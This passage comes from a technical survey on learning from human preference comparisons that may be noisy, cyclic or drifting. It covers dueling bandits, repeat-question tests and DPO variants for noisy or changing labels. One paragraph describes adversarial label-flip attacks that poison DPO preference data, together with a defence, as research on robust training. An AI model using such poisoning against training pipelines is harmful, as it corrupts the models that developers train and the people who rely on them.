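The guarantees are harder to carry over. Bogunovic and colleagues' proof relies on an exactly Gaussian posterior, which yes-or-no answers do not produce. The confidence intervals for comparisons hold only if one function h explains all the answers. If h changes, the errors in the old answers no longer average to zero around its current value, so a proof would have to bound this bias as well as the random error.

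Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) combine changing preferences, continuous options and comparisons in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, but without a kernel. They instead assume that the evaluator's loss, the negative of utility, is convex in every round. This means utility can't have separate peaks, which rules out a person who likes both the warm and cool versions but dislikes everything in between.

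Their method turns each answer into an estimate of the direction in which utility rises.

1. The program has a current setting w, such as a position for each of the d sliders.
2. It draws a random direction U of length 1 and shows the settings w + rU and w − rU, where r is a small distance.
3. It records o = 1 if the person prefers the first and o = −1 otherwise.
4. It estimates the slope of utility as

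$$\hat g=\frac{d}{2sr}\,o\,U$$

Here s describes how strongly a small difference in utility affects the choice, and equals 1/2 in the Bradley-Terry model.

5. It passes the estimate to an ordinary gradient method, which moves w towards the preferred setting.

A single estimate is very noisy. With ten sliders and r = 0.1, it always has length 100, even if the true slope is 1. At that slope, the person picks the better of the two settings at most 55% of the time. But the noise averages out over many estimates, leaving a bias that is small when r is small.

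The distance r involves a trade-off of its own. Smaller distances make the answers harder to distinguish from coin tosses, while larger ones show the person settings further from w and distort the estimated slope. Lu and colleagues balance the two by making r proportional to T^(−1/4). Their bound on dynamic regret is then of order

$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{1+\frac{P_T}{D}}$$

where P_T is the total distance that the best setting travels and D is the diameter of the set of options. With T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 if the best setting stays put and 1,414 if it crosses the whole range once. It reaches T if the best setting travels 99 times the diameter.

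The algorithm does not need P_T as an input. It runs several copies of the gradient method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that are performing well. A large step responds quickly to change, while a small one averages over more answers, so each copy has a different memory length. For 10,000 comparisons it uses eight copies, all updated from the same answers.

The method requires only the slope of the link function at zero. If random slips make the true slope smaller than the assumed value, every estimate shrinks by about the same factor, as if the step size were smaller. This is less damaging than the distorted rankings that slips can cause in a Bradley-Terry fit. However, the slope must not be zero, because if the person cannot distinguish two nearly identical photographs at all, the answers contain no information about which way to move.

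The constants are again large. One example has ten sliders, a set of options with diameter 2, and a utility that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With r = T^(−1/4)/2 and the Bradley-Terry model, even the bound for preferences that never change takes more than 900,000 comparisons to fall below the maximum possible regret.

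## Finding the fault and asking better questions

Because noise, cycles and drift need different remedies, a designer has to know which one is present, and win totals often cannot settle it.

### Different faults, same totals

Each of the four people below picks photograph A over photograph B in half of all comparisons.

| Person | A's overall share | Agreement between two answers on the same day | Agreement between an answer in the first half and one in the second |
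|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks A 70% of the time in the first half, 30% in the second | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| Prefers A in the first half and B in the second, with 10% slips | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Wakes up each day preferring A or B at random, with 10% slips | 50% | 82% | 50% |

A program that stores only the totals rates A and B as equally good for all four people. This is wrong for the second and third, who now prefer B.

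Drift can also look like a cycle. In the earlier example, a person's taste moves from warm photographs to cool ones. If the app compares warm with neutral and neutral with cool at the start, and cool with warm at the end, the first option in each pair wins 73%, 73% and 88% of the time. These add up to 2.34, above the limit of 2 for a fixed mixture of consistent rankings, even though the person had a consistent ranking whenever the app asked.

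Uneven error rates can push the sum of the win rates past the same limit. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person with one fixed order, X over Y over Z, who answers 10% of X–Y and Y–Z questions wrongly, but 30% of X–Z questions. The win rates for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X are then 90%, 90% and 30%, which add up to 2.1.

Real cycles can also stay hidden. In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person's preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel, so the totals look like those of someone who always holds that order but answers noisily. This need not mislead an optimiser, since X still beats each rival two-thirds of the time.

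### Asking the same question again

The last two columns of the first table show what separates the four people: how often they repeat an answer, and how this depends on the delay. Birnbaum's *true-and-error model* makes the idea precise. It assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a short session but may differ between sessions, and that they slip with probability e on each answer. If each session includes the same question twice, the two answers differ with probability

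$$P(\text{reversal})=2e(1-e)$$

If 18% of repeats within a session are reversals, e is 10%. The person's true preference doesn't appear in this formula, so it measures error alone. With p as the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers A, the probability of picking A both times is

$$P(\text{A twice})=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2$$

which then gives p.

The two presentations should be separated by other questions, or the person may remember the first answer. The second should also swap the positions of the options, so that someone who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves every time. Without the swap, they would look perfectly consistent.

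Birnbaum's (2013) *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* uses two tests to detect change between sessions, both of which he had applied to Regenwetter and colleagues' data. The first is the correlation between how many answers a person reverses from one block of questions to another and the gap between those blocks. The second is the variance of the number of reversals across pairs of blocks. This variance will be high if a person moves between different sets of preferences, because some pairs of blocks will match almost perfectly and others will disagree almost everywhere. Shuffling the answers many times shows how large each statistic would be by chance.

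In Birnbaum's illustration, a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, picking A in the first eight blocks and B in the other twelve, so B's overall share is 60%. If the answers were independent with that share, 48% of the repeats within a block would be reversals, but none are. The correlation between reversals and the length of the gap between blocks is 0.94.

Real people do something close to this. Birnbaum and Bahra found individuals who reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks. If the answers were independent draws with fixed probabilities, the chance of a complete reversal between any given pair of blocks would be at most one in a million. Cha, Choi and colleagues objected that the evidence against independence in earlier data did not replicate, but Birnbaum disputed their objection.

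His 2021 experiment collected far more data per person. Each of 22 people saw every choice between gambles 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed, and seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Reversals became more common as the gap grew for 21 of the 22, and the trend was significant for 15. Birnbaum and Wan had proposed a model in which the parameters behind a person's preferences drift over time, which would produce this pattern.

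So preference change was twice as common as cycles, even though other researchers had designed the set of gambles to produce cycles. That is a good reason to check for drift before switching to a model that allows cycles. However, preferences have more time to change over 30 sessions of choosing between gambles than in a single session with a photo app.

According to *individual true and error model* (2020), such experiments are also limited in practice by the need for large samples, which take multiple sessions that can each last an hour or more. Repeats also cannot reveal some kinds of change, such as the random flips behind Suk and Agarwal's T/8 bound.

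### How many repeats does it take?

Suppose the app repeats one question n times early in the search and n times late. To detect a change in A's winning rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time, it needs about

$$n=\frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two rates.

| Change in A's winning rate | Repeats needed in each period |
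|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 356 |
| 70% to 50% | 93 |
| 70% to 30% | 24 |
| 90% to 50% | 20 |

Detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, which turns a clear preference into indifference, takes 186 answers to a single question. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, uses sessions of 40 questions and assumes that preferences stay roughly the same throughout. Even if half of those questions were the same question, asked ten times early in the session and ten times late, the chance of detecting this fall would be only about 14%. With that many repeats, a rate that started at 90% would have to drop to about 32% for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

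With a crowd, repeating questions adds few answers to the total. In Yasuda and Toda's singing test, 186 repeats would have used less than 1% of the answers. But repeats spread over a crowd measure whether the average answer has changed. They would not detect a change if half of the listeners moved one way and half the other, and they could show a change merely because different listeners took part later.

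The last row of the table suggests that repeating questions whose answers were clear takes less effort as a check on a single person. Repeating a pair that started near 50% shows little unless the person develops a strong preference.

### Mixing up the order

The false cycle in the drifting example arose because the app asked about different pairs at different times. Shuffling the three questions throughout the search would replace the cycle with false indifference, since equal numbers of answers from before and after the change average out at 50%. This is less harmful because the program doesn't learn a wrong order with confidence, but detecting the drift still requires repeated questions.

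An optimiser cannot freely shuffle the order of its questions, because its next question depends on earlier answers. The order may also be part of the method, as in the food-extruder trial, which compared each sample with the previous one. Erarslan and colleagues do not separately model the effects of presentation order or carry-over from one sample to the next. Suppose an operator picks the more recent sample 60% of the time when both are equally good. If all the samples were equally good, a Bradley-Terry fit without a kernel or regulariser would still place each new one about 0.4 units above the one before, so after ten steps the last sample would seem about 4 units better than the first.

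Occasionally retesting an old setting would expose this. If the operator tastes the first sample again after the last one and prefers it, the apparent progress came at least partly from the tasting order.

### Ratings when the scale moves

Order matters even more for ratings. Suppose A deserves a score of 5.0 and B a score of 5.2, and the rater becomes stricter by 0.02 with every item. If the rater scores A in trials 1–20 and B in trials 21–40, the averages are 4.79 for A and 4.59 for B, so B appears 0.2 worse than A when it is actually 0.2 better. Collecting more ratings in the same order makes the error larger, because it puts more trials between the middle of A's block and the middle of B's.

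Alternating between A and B removes most of the error from drift. B then comes one trial later than A on average, so its lead shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.18. Repeating the order A, B, B, A ten times removes the error entirely if the drift is steady.

A side-by-side comparison removes drift in how an evaluator uses the rating scale, even if that drift is uneven, but it does not remove drift in the evaluator's preferences. If B's appeal starts 0.2 above A's and falls by 0.02 per trial relative to it, the two are level after ten trials and A is ahead from then on. Later comparisons correctly favour A, but the earlier answers still favour B.

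Yasuda and Toda list four rating biases that comparisons avoid: shifting all scores by the same amount, compressing them into part of the scale, stretching them to fill the whole scale, and treating the steps between labels as uneven. Stretching is a particular danger in optimisation because the options on screen become uniformly good as the search improves. A rater who likes to use the whole scale will then give low scores to pictures that would have scored highly at the start, which could make the search appear to be moving in the wrong direction.

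*Reference items* are fixed options shown at intervals to help track such changes. MUSHRA, a standard listening test, hides a high-quality reference and a deliberately poor "anchor" among the clips. Yasuda and Toda note that MUSHRA avoids compression and uneven labels but not uniform shifts or stretching. An analyst can correct for a uniform shift by subtracting the change in the reference's score, provided the rater's opinion of the reference has not changed.

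Testing that condition requires at least two references. Suppose the app asks the person to score the same two pictures, one warm and one cool, every ten trials. If both scores fall by half a point, the person has probably become stricter. If the warm picture started well above the cool one and now scores below it, their taste has probably changed. If the gap shrinks but the order stays the same, their taste may have shifted a little, or they may be using less of the scale. Repeated side-by-side comparisons of the two pictures would help to decide which.

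Another type of reference item has an obvious right answer. Birnbaum's 2021 experiment included choices in which one gamble was plainly better than the other. A later paper, *dominance and transitivity*, summarises the results: five people picked the worse gamble more than half of the time. Two of them did so in all 60 tests, although they were almost perfectly consistent on 720 other trials. A quality filter would have removed these two as careless, even though their answers were among the most reliable in the experiment. Failing a check shows that something is wrong, but not that the answers are random. These two people may have misunderstood the questions or had an unusual reason for their choices.

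### Learning from the model's mistakes

Repeats and reference items use up questions, but measuring prediction errors requires no extra ones, because the model gives a probability for each answer before it arrives. If the model gives A a 70% chance of winning and this is correct, the average logistic loss is 0.61. If A's true rate has fallen to 50%, the average loss rises to 0.78. If the program can treat the 70% as exact, it needs about 44 new answers to detect the drop with the same error rates as before, compared with 93 early answers and 93 late ones.

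This test cannot show that the model is wrong when the model gives both options a 50% chance, because the average loss is then 0.69 whichever options people pick. Efficient search methods favour questions with uncertain answers, so they will tend to produce data on which the test cannot detect errors.

A wrong link function or a badly chosen kernel can also raise the loss, so a high loss alone is not enough to identify its cause. The pattern of errors is more informative when the program combines it with answers to repeated questions.

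| Fault | Repeats after a short delay | Repeats after a long delay | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Reversals mostly on close pairs | The same rate of reversals | As frequent as the model expects |
| Random slips | Some reversals even on easy pairs | The same rate of reversals | Too many on easy pairs |
| Habit of clicking on one side | Reversals when the options swap sides | The same rate of reversals | Depend on position |
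| Stable cycle | Few reversals if preferences are strong | Still few reversals | On the same pairs from start to finish |
| Preference drift | Few reversals if preferences are strong | More reversals | Increase as the answers behind the model age |

A short session will seldom give a designer enough data to fill in a row with confidence, and a person may have several of these faults at once. The table can still help the designer decide which question to add. For example, if prediction errors are increasing, repeating an early question will be more informative than repeating a recent one.

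### Six ways to ask

The way a program collects answers affects how much it can learn from each one. Ou and colleagues compared six answer interfaces in a paper written in 2022 and posted in 2026. They recruited 635 people online and kept 360 after quality checks, 30 for each combination of interface and task. Each person either tuned four settings of a news-summarising program for each of three articles or adjusted five colour settings for each of three photographs. People saw nearly random settings in the first four rounds, and then an optimiser chose the settings until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

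Every interface included an "I don't know" option.

| Interface | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Score one option on a slider | Took more rounds than the other interfaces and more time per option |
| Choose between two, ties allowed | Quick rounds, and faster per option than scoring one at a time |
| Score several options on separate sliders | Longer rounds but fewer of them than with a single slider |
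| Rank several, no ties | More "I don't know" answers than in the rankings that allowed ties |
| Rank several, ties allowed | More ties than when choosing between two |
| Place several on a labelled scale, ties allowed | The most ties and, for photographs, the fewest "I don't know" answers among the choice and ranking interfaces |

Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale, which ran from "terrible" to "excellent" and recorded both the order of the options and the distance between them. In the photograph task, people rated the clarity of their own feedback about 14 points higher out of 100 when they used this scale than when they chose between two options. They recommend choosing between two options when speed matters most, and advise against scoring one option at a time in any sequential task.

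The evidence that the labelled scale leads to better results is weaker than their summary suggests. They state that it achieved significantly higher utility than every other interface in both tasks. The detailed results support this for photographs but not for text, where the scale did not differ significantly from the two ranking interfaces or from separate sliders. It did differ significantly from choosing between two options, but if the signs of the differences mean the same as in the photograph task, choosing between two did better.

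This utility is also mostly the optimiser's own estimate. A utility function learned from rankings has no natural unit, so a higher value under one interface does not mean that people ended up with better pictures.

The interfaces also used different optimisers, with one for scores, one for pairs and an extended version of the pairs optimiser for lists. The pair and list optimisers ignored ties and "I don't know" answers because they had no model of indifference like the one Erarslan and colleagues use. They also appear to have used only the order of the options on the labelled scale, not the distances between them. A method that used all of this information might benefit more from the richer interfaces.

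Nobody answered the same question twice as a check, so the experiment can't show which interface produces the most repeatable answers or is least affected by drift. The labelled scale gives separate rankings a common standard, which they otherwise lack unless some option appears in both. But if "excellent" means something stricter in round 15 than in round 2, the labels bring scale drift back. The optimiser for lists always included the current best option, which could serve as a reference item for as long as it stayed the best, without making the list longer.

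### Rating first, then comparing

A program can also switch between ratings and comparisons as the search goes on. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best k options in a list when each evaluation can be either a thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating or a comparison. Both depend on the same latent utility f:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up for }i)=\Phi\big(\beta_0(f(i)-c)\big),\qquad P(i\succ j)=\Phi\big(\beta_1(f(i)-f(j))\big)$$

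Here c is the rater's threshold for approval, and β₀ and β₁ describe how accurate ratings and comparisons are.

In each round, the algorithm estimates a cut-off that k options are expected to exceed. It then calculates the expected loss from options on the wrong side, based on how far a selected option might fall below the cut-off or a rejected one might rise above it. It chooses the evaluation that should reduce this loss the most per unit of cost. Near the end of the budget, it switches to the *knowledge gradient*, a rule that picks the evaluation with the largest expected improvement in the final selection. That rule can get stuck if used from the start, because often no single yes-or-no answer would change the current selection.

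The first version of Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm favoured ratings too much because ratings, unlike comparisons, provide information about the average utility of all the options. Learning this average reduces uncertainty about every option but does not help to rank them. Goldberger and Rudi corrected this by letting the cut-off move with the utilities.

They tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 options and a budget equal to the cost of four ratings per option. Ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and a comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating. In the example they show in detail, the algorithm spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, spread widely at first and then focused on promising options. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between options near the cut-off.

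Using ratings alone left a final shortfall in utility 1.3 to 16 times as large as using a mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when they cost twice as much as ratings. When they cost three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture. A simple rule that split the budget equally between ratings and comparisons came close to the adaptive method in some cases, but the adaptive method did better in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The simple rule may be good enough for a small project.

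The method still worked when raters had different thresholds. It did worse when raters were more accurate than it assumed, and in one case its shortfall was 74% larger. This happened because it assigned high confidence too early to options with several approvals and stopped collecting ratings for others.

None of these tests included a threshold that moves over time, and rating first could make the method vulnerable to such drift. In the simulations, an option one standard deviation above average gets a thumbs-up 84% of the time. If the rater's threshold rises during the rating phase, the figure falls to 69% after a rise of half a standard deviation and to 50% after a full one. Good options that the rater sees late could drop out before the comparisons begin. Rating the options in random order and including a few reference items would reduce this risk.

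### What the checks cost

Every repeat replaces a question that could have explored something new. Using 8 of 40 comparisons for checks would increase the final error by about 10% with one slider and 4% with ten, according to the convergence rates for kernel methods with a Matérn kernel (ν = 2.5). These rates describe long runs, so they are only a rough guide to a session of 40. But they suggest that checks add relatively little error in difficult searches, where each extra question helps little anyway.

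Eight checks can be enough to detect a change in preferences if the program chooses them well. Suppose that near the end of the session it repeats eight early questions for which the model gives the original winner a 90% chance of winning again. If the person's preferences haven't changed, five or fewer of the original winners will win again about 4% of the time. If the person has become indifferent, this will happen 86% of the time.

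The 90% figure is the weak point because it comes from a model that may be wrong. If the true rate was 80% all along, perhaps because of slips, the false alarm rate rises from 4% to about 20%. Repeating a few questions soon after they were first asked would help to check this, but evaluators would have to answer more questions.

Some checks also help the search. Before making a recommendation, the program can ask the person to compare it with one or two options that did well early on but later lost. If an old favourite wins, either an earlier answer was a mistake or the person's taste has changed, and in both cases the person has a better option to consider. Repeating a fixed pair of reference items measures drift more cleanly but does less to improve the final choice. In a single short session, the last few questions are probably better spent on old favourites. Fixed references make more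 sense when the same person returns for many sessions, because the measurements accumulate.

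## Training reward models and language models on human judgements

During a live search, a program can repeat a doubtful question or ask a better one, but developers of language models usually train on comparisons they collected earlier. Each record contains a prompt, two replies and the evaluator's preference. An earlier version of the model typically wrote the replies, many people judged them, and some of the judgements may be months old.

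As with the photo app, only the final result matters, which here is how far the finished model falls short of the best one. More data reduces this shortfall only if the stored judgements reflect what people want now and cover the kinds of replies the new model will write.

### From stored comparisons to a language model

In the standard form of RLHF, developers first train a *reward model*, a network r(x, a) that estimates the latent utility of reply a to prompt x. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss −log μ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where a is the preferred reply and μ is the sigmoid. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

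$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the model before this training, the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The language model that maximises the expression above gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(a|x)e^(r(x,a)/τ). Solving for r gives τ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison, so

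$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\mu\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a|x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a'|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a'|x)}\right)$$

Developers can therefore train the language model directly, by making the recorded answers as likely as possible under this formula.

Suppose training doubles the probability of reply A and halves that of reply B. With τ = 1, this corresponds to a utility difference of log 4, which means that people prefer A 80% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the same change corresponds to a preference of only 53%, and the ratio of the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million to reach 80%. When τ is small, small errors in the estimated utilities can therefore have large effects on what the model writes.

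The answers come from many people, so the fitted utilities don't describe any one person. They order replies roughly by Borda score, as any Bradley-Terry fit does when people disagree.

### Random label errors

Suppose that each stored answer has a probability η of being reversed, on top of ordinary Bradley-Terry noise. Write ℓ(a, a′) for the DPO loss on a record that a beat a′. An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), replaces this with (1 − η)ℓ(a, a′) + ηℓ(a′, a). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

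$$\hat\ell(a,a')=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(a,a')-\eta\,\ell(a',a)}{1-2\eta}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean answers. They call the method robust DPO, or rDPO.

For example, if people prefer A to B 90% of the time and η is 20%, the records favour A 74% of the time. With unlimited records for this pair, the methods fit the following preferences.

| Method | Fitted preference for A |
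|---|---|
| DPO | 74% |
| cDPO | 64% |
| rDPO | 90% |

The cDPO loss adds reversed answers to data that already contain too many. This can prevent overconfidence, but it moves the estimate further from the true value.

Another option is to build the slips into the link function, as η + (1 − 2η)μ(z) does for photographs. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this because the resulting loss does not equal the clean loss on average. However, with unlimited data, the resulting loss still has its minimum in the right place. The advantage of rDPO is that its loss stays convex in the reward difference, which makes it easier to optimise.

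A drawback of the rDPO loss is that records the model already predicts well continue to affect training. In the gradient, DPO weights each record by the probability the model assigns to the losing reply being preferred, so such records have little effect. rDPO adds η/(1 − 2η) to this weight, so when η is 40%, even a perfectly predicted record has a weight of at least 2. If each pair appears only once, a flexible enough model can reduce the rDPO loss without limit by making its preferences ever more extreme. The proof rules this out by bounding the model's parameters.

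For models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in expected reward is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

after n comparisons, if the replies from the original model cover all the features well. Errors therefore multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as for majority votes.

The omitted constants are large. For a model with 4,096 features, τ = 0.1 and the most favourable slope of the sigmoid, the formula requires about 2.7 trillion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10% of the maximum reward, even with no flips and reasonably good coverage. For general neural networks, the bound also contains a term that does not shrink with more data. The theorem is useful for showing how noise weakens the guarantee, but it gives no assurance about a real language model.

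Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, gpt2-large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier stood in for the evaluator. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 comparisons. The table shows the average sentiment score of the resulting reviews, where 1 is the most positive.

| Training data and loss | Direct training | With a separate reward model |
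|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss did worse than the standard one in direct training but better with a separate reward model. This is compatible with the 64% example, because shrinking every preference towards 50% does not change which reply ranks higher. The robust loss performed best in both columns, but the experiment matched that loss's assumptions exactly, because the flips were random, equally likely on every pair, and at a known rate.

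In practice nobody knows the rate η, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Guessing too high can be worse than guessing too low. If A truly wins 90% of the time and η is 10%, the records favour A 82% of the time. Correcting for a rate of 20% implies that A wins 103% of the time. No utility difference can produce this, so the estimated difference grows without limit.

### Errors that vary between comparisons

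A single flip rate is also unrealistic because people reverse themselves more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose A wins 95% of careful comparisons on an easy pair and 70% on a difficult one, with flip rates of 5% and 25%. If rDPO uses the average rate of 15%, it over-corrects the easy pair, estimating 108%, and under-corrects the difficult one, estimating 64%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces FA-DPO, which lets the probability of a flipped label depend on the individual comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the guarantees of FA-DPO and several related methods. It also notes that collecting more preference data does not reduce the share of wrong labels, so any bias they cause will remain.

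| Method | How it handles errors | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Corrects every record for one known flip rate | Bound on the policy's error |
| Dr. DPO | Hedges against the worst plausible noise | Bound on worst-case risk |
| Hölder-DPO | Reduces the influence of answers that look like outliers | Limit on the effect of outliers |
| ROPO | Reduces the weight of suspect records or drops them | Its algorithm converges |
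| FA-DPO | Predicts each record's flip probability from known features | Consistent if the prediction model is correct |

ROPO's convergence guarantee means only that training will stabilise, not that it will produce the policy people prefer.

FA-DPO's condition is hard to check. Like methods that remove outliers, FA-DPO could misclassify sincere answers as errors, for example if it learned to treat votes for short replies as flipped labels.

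*CompassDPO* (2026) tested several methods with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped in a set of safety comparisons. Plain DPO was very sensitive to flips. cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly, but their performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. Dr. DPO was the strongest existing method, and the paper's own method did best. rDPO scored near-perfectly on film reviews, but its decline here doesn't contradict its guarantee. At a flip rate of 30%, rDPO needs about six times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, and the training set stayed the same size. The safety labels may also have contained errors before anyone flipped them.

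An attacker can do more damage than random noise by choosing which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that in DPO with linear features, flipping a label shifts the gradient by τφ, where φ is the difference between the features of the two replies. This shift doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so the possible damage from each flip is known before training. One version of the method removes the K pairs with the most potential impact, and another gives them less weight.

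The bounds cover any attack with up to K flips and separate the effect of flips that remain after the defence from the bias that the defence introduces. Like the uncertainty weights for dueling bandits, the defence may also remove the influence of honest and unusually informative answers.

### Discounting old answers

Noise corrections don't work when preferences change a lot. Suppose people reverse their preference between two styles of reply after 80% of the data has arrived. 80% of the judgements about those styles are then wrong relative to what people want now, and rDPO requires fewer than half to be wrong.

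Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO by giving old answers less weight. If record i dates from time step tᵢ and the model is for use at time T, their method, NS-DPO, minimises

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i$$

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

They split the estimation error into a *learning* error, from randomness in the answers, and a *tracking* error, from old answers that no longer apply. The trade-off between them is the same as for sliding windows. With a fixed number of answers per step, and leaving out constants, the two parts of their reward bound are

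$$\sqrt{d(1-\gamma)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt d\,V}{(1-\gamma)T}$$

where V is the variation budget, here a limit on how far the d parameters of the best policy can move in total. Son and colleagues set 1 − γ to √(V/(dT)) and state the resulting bound on the shortfall in reward as order

$$d\,V^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many at the n^(−1/2) rate that is standard for fixed preferences. The explicit formula seems to allow a better discount than the one they chose. Setting its two parts equal gives 1 − γ = (V/T)^(2/3) and a rate of n^(−1/3). The best window length for a single preference has the same two-thirds power.

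All these rates assume that V stays fixed as the data grow. If preferences keep changing at a constant speed, V grows with T and the error stops shrinking, so collecting data for longer does not help. Collecting more answers in the same period does help, because the program can rely on answers from a shorter, more recent period. The theorem also requires a known V, a timestamp on every answer and some data in every time step.

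Son and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with eight parameters and 100 time steps, with 20 comparisons at each step. The true parameters stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. They moved by about π in total, so the formula gives a discount of about 0.94 and a memory of about 16 steps. With this discount, the first 66 steps receive about 12% of the total weight, compared with 66% under ordinary DPO.

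NS-DPO predicted new preferences much better than DPO, and its accuracy stayed above 80% for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97. The range was this wide partly because preferences had been stable for the last 34 steps, so a program with a memory of up to about 33 steps relied mainly on current answers. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually performed about as well but took longer to train. The choice of discount would probably have mattered more if preferences had still been changing at the end.

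They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated change. Accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the trained model favoured the currently preferred reply.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Opinions shift gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% for NS-DPO, about 55% for methods that ignore time |
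| Labels switch suddenly from one scoring model to another | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 percentage points when the switch is late and affects most pairs |
| Labels shift gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety | NS-DPO ahead by over 10 percentage points |
| No change | About equal |

Adding the time step to the prompt, so that DPO could learn the trend itself, made little difference.

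Real people may not change in these ways. In the opinion test, Son and colleagues blended survey answers from two countries, keeping only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2. In the other tests, they assigned comparisons to time steps at random and let scoring models supply the labels. For the helpfulness and safety data, they also set the discount using the date of the sudden change, which developers would not normally know. The experiments show that discounting works when preferences change a lot, but they don't measure how much preferences change in real datasets.

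Son and colleagues suggest using NS-DPO even when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted, because it did as well as DPO when there was no drift. But discounting always reduces the effective amount of data. With γ = 0.95 and 100 equally full time steps, the random error is about the same as with 38 equally weighted steps. This may not matter with 10,000 comparisons on common topics, but it could for topics that appear only a few times a year.

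### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting judgements by age discards valid ones along with outdated ones. Someone who used to like short replies may now want detailed ones but still care just as much about accuracy. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to restore uncertainty only where a model's predictions have started to fail.

Their program doesn't retrain the language model. For each prompt it chooses among replies from several existing models, shows one to the user and receives a score between 0 and 1. A small network predicts the score from features g of the user and the reply. A matrix A records which features the program has seen, and the uncertainty about a reply is

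$$\sigma=\sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$$

In the standard method, this uncertainty shrinks with every observation and never grows back between retraining rounds. PEARL changes the procedure as follows.

1. The program shows the reply with the highest value of predicted score + 4 × ε × σ, where ε is a running average of its recent errors for that user.
2. When the score arrives, uncertainty shrinks for replies with similar features, as usual.
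3. If the error is larger than ε, and ε is above 0.05, the program adds uncertainty back in the direction of g, in proportion to the squared error. A cap keeps uncertainty from exceeding its starting level.
4. It updates ε, giving 70% of the weight to the new error.

Suppose ε is 0.10 for a user, and the program predicts a score of 0.8 for a short reply but receives 0.3. The error of 0.5 triggers step 3, and ε rises to 0.38. The program then explores more for this user, especially among replies with similar features.

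If only 5 of 128 directions have changed, discounting all 128 adds about 26 times as much total uncertainty as discounting only those five. This assumes that the initial uncertainty is about the same in every direction and that the five changed directions are known.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy put the detection delay at one interaction. The delay is this short because the latest error carries 70% of the weight, so a careless score would trigger the same response. Step 3 took effect in about 40% of interactions, so it is better understood as a mild, frequent correction than as a reliable test for drift.

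They evaluated PEARL on PRISM, using 5,011 interactions in which a user had scored four replies and the scores differed clearly. After initial training, they simulated a shift by inverting all the scores of some users, so that those users' favourite replies became the worst. The table shows average scores after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" means always showing the reply with the highest predicted score while continuing to learn.

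| Users with inverted scores | PEARL | PEARL without step 3 | Greedy | No further learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
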